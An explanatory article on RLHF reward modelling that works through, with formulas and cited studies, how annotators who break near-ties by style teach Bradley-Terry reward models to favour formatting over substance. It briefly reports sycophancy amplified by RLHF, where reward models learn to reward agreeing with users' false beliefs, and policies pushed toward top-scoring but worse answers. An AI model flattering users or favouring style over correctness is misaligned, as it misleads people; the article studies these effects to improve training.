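# How consistently broken near-ties teach reward models to favour style

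## What does a reward model learn from, and what is a near-tie?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI chatbots on people's choices between answers. Annotators, or sometimes another AI model, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The method matters most where no program can check an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can use automatic rules to reward correct mathematics or working code, but no rule can verify the creativity or pace of a story.

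Many of the pairs that annotators see contain two answers of about the same quality, but the annotator usually still has to pick one. A choice made because of a neat list or a familiar phrase then looks exactly the same in the data as a choice made because the losing answer had a factual error. What the reward model learns from this mixture depends on how it is fitted.

### From a choice to a score

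*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four outputs give six pairs and nine give 36. To build the reward model, the researchers took the language model, removed its last layer and trained it to produce one number instead of text.

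In the final step the policy, which is the language model that writes the answers, answered a prompt and received the reward model's score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then made high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can carry the policy far from the kind of text that the annotators judged, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore add a penalty for drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

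maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and the reference policy is the model that training starts from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference policy to increase its reward.

The reward model itself usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to the results of pairwise contests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the most common basis for reward modelling. The formula makes the chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B depend on the gap between their scores:

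P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The symbol σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

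To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are poor. For one pair the loss is

−log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores both answers equally, 0.31 if the winner scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if the winner scores 1 lower. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, so the scores come to reflect how often annotators made each kind of choice. Suppose annotators picked the same kind of answer in 73 of 100 comparable pairs. The average loss is lowest when the model scores that kind of answer about 1 higher than the alternative. With a smaller lead, the model predicts too few wins, and with a larger one, the added loss on the other 27 pairs outweighs the reduction on the 73.

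The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a score has no absolute meaning. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no probability, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Ouyang and colleagues were therefore able to shift their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

Fitting a reward model is also a familiar statistical exercise. Imagine that the score is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answer, such as the number of correct claims (f₁) and the number of bullet points (f₂). Then

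r_A − r_B = w₁ × (f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂ × (f₂(A) − f₂(B))

and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers, a reduction that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace back to 1973. A feature that both answers share equally drops out. A feature that differs receives whatever weight best helps to predict the choice, given the other features. Real reward models are neural networks that form their own features, but they minimise the same loss, and nothing in that loss separates good reasons for a choice from bad ones.

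Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies this loss to the policy itself. DPO replaces the separate reward model's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

### Substance, style and spurious features

Substance is what makes an answer good for its purpose, such as correctness, relevance and completeness. Style is the surface features that can change without changing the substance: length, lists, bold text, emojis, tone, familiar phrasing. The border between them depends on the request. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) place a requested table under instruction following, the most important criterion, but rank unrequested formatting third, after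 correctness.

A spurious feature predicts which answer annotators chose in the training data but does not make an answer better. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give the example of annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers when the quality of the content is the same. They use "spurious" for a feature that should not steer the policy's behaviour once people are using the policy, and they say explicitly that such a feature may still influence annotators. The length of an answer, for instance, may cause an annotator to choose it. Their mathematics then assumes that human preferences stay the same when only spurious features change. This is hard to reconcile with their example unless "preferences" means what people would want on reflection rather than what they clicked.

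Stylistic features can help readers. For example, numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. A feature is spurious to the extent that annotators reward it where it doesn't help readers.

### True ties and unseen differences

A near-tie is a pair of answers whose difference in substance is absent or too small for the annotator to detect reliably. In a true tie, the answers do not differ in substance. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) defines a tie in this strict sense, as two responses with identical core features, which determine quality, and different spurious features. In other near-ties, one answer is better but the annotator cannot tell. For example, two answers may explain the same tax rule equally fluently, but one gives last year's threshold. An annotator who does not know the threshold, and does not look it up, will see the answers as equally good.

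A true tie and a pair with an unseen difference in quality look the same to the annotator. Choosing by style does no direct harm in a true tie, since either answer would do, but it can lead the annotator to pick the worse answer when there is an unseen difference.

Some projects ask annotators to distinguish ties from uncertainty. Under the guidelines in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), annotators may record a tie only when neither response is a stable, explainable winner, and they must not use a tie to express uncertainty when one response has a clear advantage. Such a rule can make annotators look harder, but it cannot help them find a difference they lack the knowledge to detect, and an honest annotator will record a tie in that case.

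Near-ties are common partly because both answers in a pair can come from the same policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, gave this as the reason similar pairs played a large part in training, and noted that such pairs have no unambiguous right label. Data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, are consistent with this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the share of ties there rises as models get closer in quality, with a median of 21.1% among closely matched models. Voters declared these ties, so they include both true ties and differences that voters missed, in unknown proportions.

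### What datasets do with near-ties

The people who collect comparisons have to decide how annotators may label such a pair. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair. Each could call either response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject both as invalid, but could not call them equal. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look closely at small differences. Some annotators still wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal.

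The guidelines for "slightly better" come close to describing a near-tie. Annotators should use the label only when the responses do not differ in instruction following or correctness, and minor differences in clarity or formatting are enough to justify it. If everything else is equal, they should prefer the shorter answer. In the published example, both responses explain photosynthesis correctly, and the longer one is preferred for its style and formatting as well as some additional facts.

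There is an argument for forcing annotators to choose. They had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, they still preferred one response overall. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that direct comparison picks up distinctions that a five-point scale misses. They may well be right, although a shared taste in formatting would produce a similar figure.

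Other projects record how strong each preference is and keep the weak ones. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to choose a response and then grade the choice on four levels, the lowest of which was "negligibly better / unsure". That label combines differences too small to matter with differences the annotator could not judge. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which used short video clips instead of text, treated these as separate answers. Annotators could mark two clips as equally good, which the researchers stored as an even split, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out.

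When annotators can declare a tie, developers often discard the result. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26.32% of the annotations in its version of MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair, and ignores them in training and evaluation. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) removes all ties from a new set of 6,858 comparisons between AI-built websites. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta filtered out samples with similar responses before training the reward model. Developers can also keep ties as ties, as in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which gives them their own probability.

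The number of recorded near-ties also depends on who runs the annotation. In HelpSteer3-Preference, which has over 40,000 pairs and the same forced-choice scale, judgements of multilingual answers cluster around zero, while those of general, scientific and coding answers cluster around a clear "better". Different vendors supplied the annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that one vendor had trained its staff, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer verdicts. They also say the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

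### Random and systematic error

An annotator who cannot tell which answer is better will sometimes pick the worse one. If these mistakes are random, they favour the longer answer about as often as the shorter one over many pairs. If annotators instead settle every doubtful case by choosing the longer answer, their mistakes in those cases all favour length. This error is systematic, and collecting more pairs from the same annotators will not remove it.

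The Bradley-Terry model allows only for random error. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to it: every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the answer with the higher total wins. The difference between the two biases in a pair must follow a standard logistic distribution, which is symmetric around zero, and must be drawn independently for each pair. A shared preference for long answers violates these requirements. The formula has no separate term for that preference, so the reward model's scores must reflect it to predict the choices well.

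HelpSteer2-Preference contains a small lean that may be of this kind. Overall, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Among slight preferences the split was 18.5% to 14.8%, so the second response won about 56% of the slight preferences, against roughly 52% of the stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may favour what they read last. If reading order is the cause, the damage is limited, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and has no information about which came second, so it cannot learn to prefer second place. It can learn to prefer length and formatting, because they are part of the text it scores.

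The usual cleaning steps remove random errors more often than consistent ones. HelpSteer2-Preference averaged the three most similar votes on each pair and rounded the result. It dropped 10% of pairs because their votes were too far apart, and a further 22% because their average rounded to zero. When annotators guess at random on a near-tie, they will often cast two votes of "slightly better" for one response and one for the other, so the pair is dropped. If all three annotators prefer the response with headings, their votes match and the pair stays in the data. Slight preferences make up about 43% of the remaining training pairs. Some of them reflect real differences in clarity, but the votes alone cannot show how many.

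## Why does a consistent tie-break teach style when random guessing does not?

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 choices from an annotator who cares about substance and turns to style only when two answers look equally good. In every pair, one answer is better in substance and one has more style, such as headings and bold text. Style and substance are unrelated, so the better answer is the styled one in 500 pairs and the plain one in the other 500.

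Two numbers describe the annotator. The detection rate, d, is the share of pairs in which the annotator sees which answer is better, and in those pairs they always pick it. The tie-break rate, q, is how often they pick the styled answer when they see no difference. As a hypothetical example, let d be 0.2 and q be 0.65.

### From choices to weights

Of the 500 pairs in which the better answer is styled, the annotator sees the difference in 100 and picks the better answer every time. In the other 400, they see no difference and pick the styled answer 65% of the time, which is 260 times. Because the styled answer is also the better one in these pairs, the annotator picks the better answer in 360 of the 500.

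In the 500 pairs where the better answer is plain, the annotator again sees the difference in 100. In the remaining 400 they again pick the styled answer 260 times, but now it is the worse one. The better answer gets only the other 140, so it wins 240 of 500. As formulas:

P(better and styled beats worse and plain) = d + (1 − d) × q = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.72

P(better and plain beats worse and styled) = d + (1 − d) × (1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48

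Now fit a reward model that adds one weight to an answer's score for being better and another for being styled. In the first kind of pair the winning answer's lead is the sum of the two weights, and in the second kind it is their difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), give the score difference behind each win rate:

w_substance + w_style = log(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.944

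w_substance − w_style = log(0.48 / 0.52) = −0.080

Half the sum of the two right-hand sides gives a substance weight of 0.432, and half their difference gives a style weight of 0.512.

We can read the weights off the win rates in this way because of a result in preference learning. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true choice probabilities whenever some set of scores can produce them. If no scores can, minimising the loss finds the closest fit, and pairs that come up more often count for more. In the example, two weights have to match two probabilities, so the fit is exact. The weights would therefore be the same if the better answer were styled in 80% of pairs instead of half.

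The reward model scores the worse, styled answer 0.08 higher than the better, plain one. The gap is small, but it appears even though the annotator always chose the better answer when they could see a difference in quality. Of the 1,000 pairs, the annotator chose the better answer in 600 and the styled answer in 620. Style therefore predicts the annotator's choices slightly better than substance does, and the reward model is trained to predict those choices.

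The labels don't show which 200 choices were informed and which 800 were tie-breaks. Even a correct label can be chosen for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that write a critique before they choose, and found that in several leading models, 20–30% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique. In one example, a judge called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and picked the right one because it was better structured. The human critique had rejected the other answer for historical inaccuracies.

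### The same annotator with a coin

Suppose the annotator tosses a coin whenever they see no difference, so q is 0.5. The better answer now wins 100 + 200 = 300 of 500 pairs, whether it is styled or plain. Both win rates are 60% and both log-odds are 0.405, so the substance weight is 0.405 and the style weight is zero.

Both annotators pick the better answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs, so an audit against expert verdicts would give each a score of 60%. Yet the reward model trained on the coin-tosser's choices ranks every pair correctly, provided it can detect differences in substance and has enough data. The one trained on the style-follower's choices ranks only half of the pairs correctly, those where the better answer is also the styled one. A developer who knows only how often annotators are wrong can't tell which of these reward models they will get.

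Random guessing still weakens the substance signal, and a weaker signal takes more data to find. An annotator who saw the difference in 80% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest would produce a substance weight of 2.197, over five times as large. Real reward models also lose accuracy gradually as more labels become random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them random.

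*PaTaRM* (2025) is consistent with this, even though a Bradley-Terry reward model there fell to chance at 50% noise. The paper flipped labels instead of replacing them with coin tosses. If the original labels are right, flipping a random half leaves as many wrong as right, which is the same as tossing a coin for every pair. Replacing a random half with coin tosses leaves about three quarters of the labels right.

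Systematic error is more dangerous than random error only if it depends on a feature of the answers. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained small models to predict simulated human ratings from the scores of ten AI judges, then corrupted some of the ratings. The models performed fairly well with random noise but worse with raters who consistently scored up to two points too high or too low. That supports the general contrast, but this bias would vanish from pairwise data, because a rater who adds two points to every answer still picks the same winner. A preference for headings can change the winner, because one answer in the pair has more of them.

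Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for a different suspected cause, annotators' stress while they work. If the effects of stress on their choices are independent and average out to zero, they fade as the data grow. But if a fifth of all annotations lean 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score difference rises by about 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and it is still a hypothesis that stress affects preference data this way.

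The calculation also shows that a lean can survive averaging even if annotators work independently and never influence one another, if many of them have the same taste. Correlation between annotators affects how much information their votes contain. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the votes contain only as much information as about 48 independent ones, but the average shift is still three points.

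The argument also applies beyond formatting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a parallel result for answers that endorse a user's false belief. If annotators are biased towards agreement, the reward model learns to reward agreeing more highly. Moya and colleagues prove a general version for spurious features. If preferred answers have more of a feature on average than rejected ones, the reward model will generally give that feature some weight.

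### How low must detection be?

Style outweighs substance when the better, plain answer loses more often than it wins against the worse, styled one:

d + (1 − d) × (1 − q) < 1/2

Rearranging the condition gives d < 1 − 1/(2q). For q = 0.65 the threshold is about 0.23, just above the example annotator's detection rate of 0.2. The threshold falls to 0.09 for a weaker habit (q = 0.55) and rises to 0.375 for a stronger one (q = 0.8). Even an annotator who always breaks ties in favour of style has to miss more than half of the differences before style outweighs substance.

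The style weight does not suddenly appear at the threshold. It is positive at any detection rate below 100%, as the results for q = 0.65 show:

| Detection rate | Better and styled wins | Better and plain wins | Substance weight | Style weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 93% | 87% | 2.244 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 1.141 | 0.410 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 48% | 0.432 | 0.512 |
| 0.1 | 68.5% | 41.5% | 0.217 | 0.560 |
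| 0 | 65% | 35% | 0 | 0.619 |

Style comes to outweigh substance mainly because substance stops predicting the choices. As the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the substance weight falls by about 90%, while the style weight rises by about 60%.

People are likely to detect a smaller share of models' mistakes as the models improve. A weak model makes mistakes that almost anyone can spot, such as ignoring half of the question. In better models, more of the remaining mistakes take expertise or time to find, such as an outdated legal rule or a bug that appears only with unusual input.

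Data from Chatbot Arena are consistent with this, but only indirectly. Ties are more common between closely matched models, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a correlation of −0.575 between the share of ties and the size of the preference gap. But two weak models can also be closely matched, so this correlation does not show that detection falls as models get stronger.

Developers can work against the trend by choosing harder prompts, which make even strong models fail visibly, hiring specialists, or giving annotators more time and tools. Simply asking for finer verdicts on near-equal answers is riskier. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about its researchers' theorem on spurious features, warns that these features are especially likely to corrupt this kind of judgement. If such a feature sways the judge even slightly, the winning answers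 will tend to have more of it, and training on these slight preferences can increase its weight.

### How a last resort becomes an exchange rate

The annotator in the example follows a lexicographic rule, named after the way dictionaries order words. The second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Similarly, style matters to this annotator only if the answers look equal in substance, and no amount of formatting makes up for a flaw they can see.

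An additive score cannot represent an annotator's rule of using style only to break near-ties in substance. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues split the reward difference into a core part and a spurious part, and the spurious part counts in every comparison, including those where the difference in substance is obvious. Style can therefore offset substance at a fixed rate. In the example, one step of style is worth 0.512 / 0.432, or about 1.19 steps of substance.

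The consequences are worse when features vary by degree. Suppose the reward model counts steps, and one answer is two steps worse in substance but has two more steps of style. It loses 0.864 points for substance and gains 1.024 for style, so it gets the higher score. The annotator might have noticed a two-step difference in substance every time and rejected that answer, but the reward model could not have learned this from the 1,000 training pairs, which contained only one-step differences.

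Additive weights can imitate a lexicographic rule if the smallest visible difference in substance outweighs all the style an answer could contain. Training does not produce such weights here because it fits win rates. An annotator who cares only about substance, but misses 80% of the differences and breaks those ties by style, has almost the same win rates as one who sees every difference and values style a little more than substance.

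More varied pairs would not make the two easy to tell apart. Suppose the developer adds pairs in which both answers have the same style, and the annotator tosses a coin when they see no difference between them. The better answer wins 60% of these, and the fitted weights predict 60.6%. In pairs with equal substance, the styled answer wins 65%, and the weights predict 62.5%. A developer who checked the reward model's predictions against new choices from this annotator would find them very accurate.

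Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object more generally to inferring importance from how often people choose something. They compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerously wrong medical advice. Annotators might choose the corrected answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Near-ties create the opposite problem. If annotators rarely notice a serious medical error, the correct answer wins only slightly more than half the time. The reward model then learns a small penalty for the error, because the learned weight reflects how visible a difference is as well as how much it matters.

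Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated a Bradley-Terry learner trained on the choices of people who settle hard cases by a rule of their own. The learner estimated how much a simulated person cared about each of five features when choosing who should receive a scarce resource, as in kidney allocation. When the choice was clear, the person answered as the Bradley-Terry model expects. When they were torn or indifferent, they used one of three rules. Flanigan and Si repeated each test with 40 different sets of true priorities.

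If the person tossed a coin, the learned weights were wrong but didn't lean in either of the two directions the researchers checked. If the person followed the most important feature that clearly favoured one option, the learner overestimated the person's top priority in 38 of 40 runs. On average, it gave that priority an extra 0.13 out of a total weight of 1. If the person chose the recipient most like themselves, the learned weights moved towards the person's own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs.

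Breaking ties by style is most like the last of these rules. An annotator who falls back on headings adds a consideration that should hardly count, as does a person who favours recipients similar to themselves. The simulated people who used the lexicographic rule fell back on their most important criterion, so the learner gave too much weight to something they did value.

The distorted weights often did little damage on average. Choosing by similarity lost 2.6% of the benefit available in a typical decision, compared with 1.1% for the lexicographic rule and 0.5% for the coin. In the worst decision the researchers could construct, similarity lost 39% of the largest benefit at stake, the coin lost 21% and the lexicographic rule lost 17%. The coin did more harm there than the lexicographic rule, even though its errors had no direction. The worst case matters for chatbots because training pushes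 a policy towards whatever answers score highest, and these may be unlike the answers in a typical training pair.

### What could keep style in its place?

An additive score can still judge clear cases correctly. Suppose the reward model can measure the size of a difference in substance, and the training data also include pairs in which one answer is ten steps better. With the weights from the example, the better answer gains 4.32 points for substance and loses at most 0.51 to a single step of style, so the reward model predicts that it wins about 98% of the time. Reversing the ranking would take more than eight extra steps of style. If annotators do choose the better answer that often, enough clear pairs will keep the substance weight at least this high, and style would decide only the close contests.

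This safeguard depends on measuring the size of differences, but ordinary labels record only which answer won. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer, for over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The first model should have some advantage, since it was trained on the quantity it was predicting. Still, the size of the gap suggests that plain choices are a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

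Measures of preference strength have errors of their own. In *ResponseRank*'s experiments, a method that learns from preference strength did worse than the baseline after the researchers scrambled half of the strength information, though a version that ranked fewer pairs at a time was much more robust. Even careful measurement cannot account for an error the annotator has not noticed, because the annotator will offer nothing to have it fixed.

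The reward model must also be able to recognise substance. Suppose it correctly identifies the better answer in only 75% of pairs but always detects style correctly. When it classifies the styled answer as better, that answer wins 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 67% of the time. When it classifies the plain answer as better, that answer wins 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 43% of the time. The fitted substance weight falls from 0.432 to 0.213, while the style weight barely changes, from 0.512 to 0.495. This imbalance is plausible because headings are visible in the text, while spotting an outdated tax threshold takes outside knowledge.

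Disagreement about style can protect a reward model better than any of this. If half of the annotators pick the styled answer in 65% of unclear cases and the other half pick the plain one equally often, the average tie-break rate is 0.5 and the style weight is zero. An uneven split also helps. If 70% of annotators favour style and 30% favour plain answers, the average rate is 0.56. At a detection rate of 0.2, the style weight is then 0.201 and the substance weight is 0.410, so the better answer again scores higher.

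Opposite habits cancel only if they occur on the same kind of prompt. If programmers like bullet points and judges of fiction dislike them, the reward model can learn both tastes, because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer. The way companies organise annotation may also make opposite habits less common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a few vendors and platforms often supply the annotators, who may then work under the same policies and use the same tools.

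## Would more data or a better learner remove the style weight?

The 1,000 choices in the worked example matched the annotator's true win rates exactly, so the style weight of 0.512 is not due to sampling error. A million more pairs from the same annotator would produce the same weight. More data would also make the reward model's mistake more likely. The better, plain answer wins 48% of the time against the worse, styled one, and the reward model ranks the two correctly only if the better answer happens to win more than half of these pairs in the sample. The chance of that is about 17% with 1,000 pairs in total, half of them of this kind, and about 0.2% with 10,000.

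*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, by Moya and colleagues, works out what a model with any number of features would learn from unlimited data.

### The weights as averages over pairs

Their formula uses two statistics, both computed from the winning answer's features minus the losing answer's in each pair. The mean feature difference, μ, is the average of these differences over all pairs. If it is positive for style, winners have more style than losers on average. The second-moment matrix, Σ, holds the average product of the differences in every two features. Its diagonal entries are the average squared differences, which show how much the two answers in a pair usually differ in each feature. The other entries show whether the answer with more of one feature also tends to have more of another.

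During training, each pair pushes the weights in the direction of its own feature difference. The push is strong if the model gave the annotator's actual choice a low probability, and weak if it gave that choice a high one. At the lowest average loss, the pushes from all pairs cancel out. If scores lie close together, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4, and the condition becomes

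½ μ − ¼ Σw = 0, and therefore w = 2 Σ⁻¹ μ

This version is for a reward model. For DPO, dividing the result by β gives the change from the reference policy's weights.

In the worked example, each difference is either +1 or −1. The better answer was chosen 600 times and the worse one 400 times, so the mean difference in substance is 0.20. The styled answer was chosen 620 times, so the mean difference in style is 0.24. The diagonal entries of Σ are 1 because every difference is ±1, and the others are 0 because the better answer was the styled one in exactly half of the pairs. The approximate weights are therefore 0.40 for substance and 0.48 for style, while the exact values are 0.432 and 0.512. Both approximations are a little low, but style still has the larger weight.

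For this kind of annotator, the mean difference in substance is the detection rate, d, and the mean difference in style is (1 − d) × (2q − 1), so neither depends on the size of the dataset.

### When better answers also tend to have more style

The theorem by Moya and colleagues covers more than mean bias, the case in which winners have more of a spurious feature than losers on average. A feature will generally also receive some weight through correlation leakage, where it goes together with substance, so that some of the weight meant for substance ends up on the feature. With one feature of each kind, both scaled as in the example, and an average product of ρ between their differences, the formula becomes

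w_style = 2 × (μ_style − ρ × μ_substance) / (1 − ρ²)

The correlation term in the theorem has a minus sign, so it removes the part of style's advantage that comes from styled answers usually being better. Suppose the better answer is the styled one in 80% of pairs, so ρ is 0.6, and the annotator tosses a coin whenever they see no difference. The better answer still wins 60% of the time, so μ_substance is 0.20. Styled answers win 56% of the time because they are usually better, so μ_style is 0.12. The correlation term, 0.6 × 0.20, is also 0.12, so the style weight is zero. If the annotator breaks ties by style instead, μ_substance is 0.344, μ_style is 0.36, and the style weight is 0.48 again.

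Moya and colleagues allow for such cancellations with the word "generically", which excludes exceptional combinations of values. This exception is important because it covers every case in which annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on substance alone. A correlation between style and quality is then harmless, provided that the reward model can measure substance. Style gains weight when it helps to predict choices that substance has not already explained, as it does when annotators consistently break near-ties by style.

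Correlation becomes a problem when the reward model measures substance badly. Take the coin-tossing annotator again, with the better answer styled in 80% of pairs, but suppose the reward model identifies the better answer only 75% of the time, whatever its style. The formula now gives a weight of about 0.14 to the model's estimate of substance and 0.20 to style. The annotator never used style, but style helps predict the quality that the model's estimate misses. More pairs would not remove this weight either, unless they also improved the model's estimate of substance.

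### Why the error survives unlimited data

Moya and colleagues then ask how well the learned weights work on new pairs in which style and preference are related differently than in the training data. They split the shortfall into two parts. The estimation error comes from the limited number of training pairs, n, and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The shift error is the gap between the weights that unlimited training data would produce and the weights that would suit the new pairs best. It does not depend on n, so more data from the same source cannot reduce it.

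They tested this with a linear model that had five causal features, which determine quality, and five spurious ones. The spurious features had a correlation of 0.75 in training and flipped sign in the test. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on new pairs of the training kind rose slightly, while accuracy on the flipped pairs levelled off just below chance. Accuracy that low suggests the spurious features helped to predict the labels in their own right, much as style does when an annotator uses it to break ties.

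A small neural network showed the same plateau. Moya and colleagues used a random nonlinear function to mix its causal and spurious features, so the network had to learn to separate them. When they reversed the spurious correlation, the network ranked only about a quarter of the pairs correctly, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help.

In Moya and colleagues' analysis, a spurious weight does damage only if the relation between the feature and people's preferences changes. If the relation disappears, the weight adds noise to the scores, and if it reverses, the weight hurts as much as it used to help. Style tie-breaks do damage even without such a change. Moya and colleagues measure success by how well the model predicts preferences, which in training are the recorded choices, and some of these choices are wrong about substance when annotators miss mistakes.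 The reward model in the worked example misranks half of all pairs even though the relation stays the same.

### Which assumptions matter?

The straight-line approximation requires small score differences, so it suits near-ties. It misstates the choice probability by less than 2 percentage points for differences of up to 1, and by less than 12 points for differences of up to 2. It is much less accurate for an annotator who notices most differences. At a detection rate of 0.8, it gives weights of 1.6 and 0.12, while the exact weights are 2.244 and 0.343. Moya and colleagues offer a correction that accounts for the flattening of the logistic curve. In the worked example, the correction raises the estimates to 0.443 and 0.532, slightly above the exact values for that example.

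They also assume a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of fixed features. Real language models are not log-linear. The plateau can still occur without this assumption, as it did in the experiment with the small neural network, but the exact formula no longer holds.

The assumption that fits worst is that spurious features do not affect human preferences. An annotator who breaks ties by style violates it every time two answers look equally good. The theorem can still apply, because Moya and colleagues say that their theory depends only on the statistics of feature differences and does not need annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The formula contains μ and Σ but no term for why winners have more style. A taste for headings, a habit of guessing in favour of the longer answer or an accident of data collection would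 therefore all produce the same weight if they produced the same averages.

The calculation of the style weight therefore holds without the assumption, which is needed only for the claim that the correct weight is zero. If people do value headings a little, some of the learned weight is legitimate, and a developer has to decide how much by finding out what readers want, not from the formula. The assumption also helps the argument less than it appears to. If it held for the recorded choices, and those choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, mean bias and correlation leakage would cancel and unlimited data would leave no style weight.

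### Could a cleverer method separate taste from inattention?

Xing (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the true difference in value times the annotator's attention, plus a default. The default is anything that tips the choice regardless of value, such as reading order or format. Xing proves that if attention is the same for every pair and the default is a steady preference for familiar formats, Bradley-Terry scores fit the choices perfectly. Each answer's score is then its true value times attention, plus a bonus for its format.

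A second proof shows that a better method cannot subtract the bonus afterwards using the observed choices alone. For any assumed true values of the answers, however absurd, some set of defaults reproduces those choices exactly. Because these combinations of values and defaults all predict the same data, a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. Ruling some out requires something more, such as an assumption about which features should not count or a different kind of measurement.

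Testing whether a single score for each answer can explain the choices would not detect a shared taste for style. If such scores explain the choices, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Attention that varies from pair to pair can break this rule, even when the better answer wins most of the time in every pair. Xing found larger violations in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain. No set of scores could fit 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. But a steady bonus for headings does not break the rule, so a dataset could pass this test and still contain many style-based choices.

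Xing recommends recording how long annotators take. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time gave information about the size of the difference that the choice alone did not. However, these people could see the bars they were comparing, whereas an annotator who does not know that a tax threshold is out of date has no reason to take more or less time than over a true tie. Timing can probably help to identify pairs that looked close to the annotator, but not which of them contained a serious mistake that the annotator missed.

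### Networks learn easy features first

In the calculations so far, the learner starts with measurements of style and substance. A neural network has to learn its own, and some are easier to learn than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit simple features before complex ones, sometimes even when the complex ones predict better. This can happen through gradient starvation, in which an easy feature explains most of the labels, so little error remains and the harder features receive only weak updates. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) recounts the formal definition of gradient starvation, which is that a network responds less to one feature as another becomes stronger.

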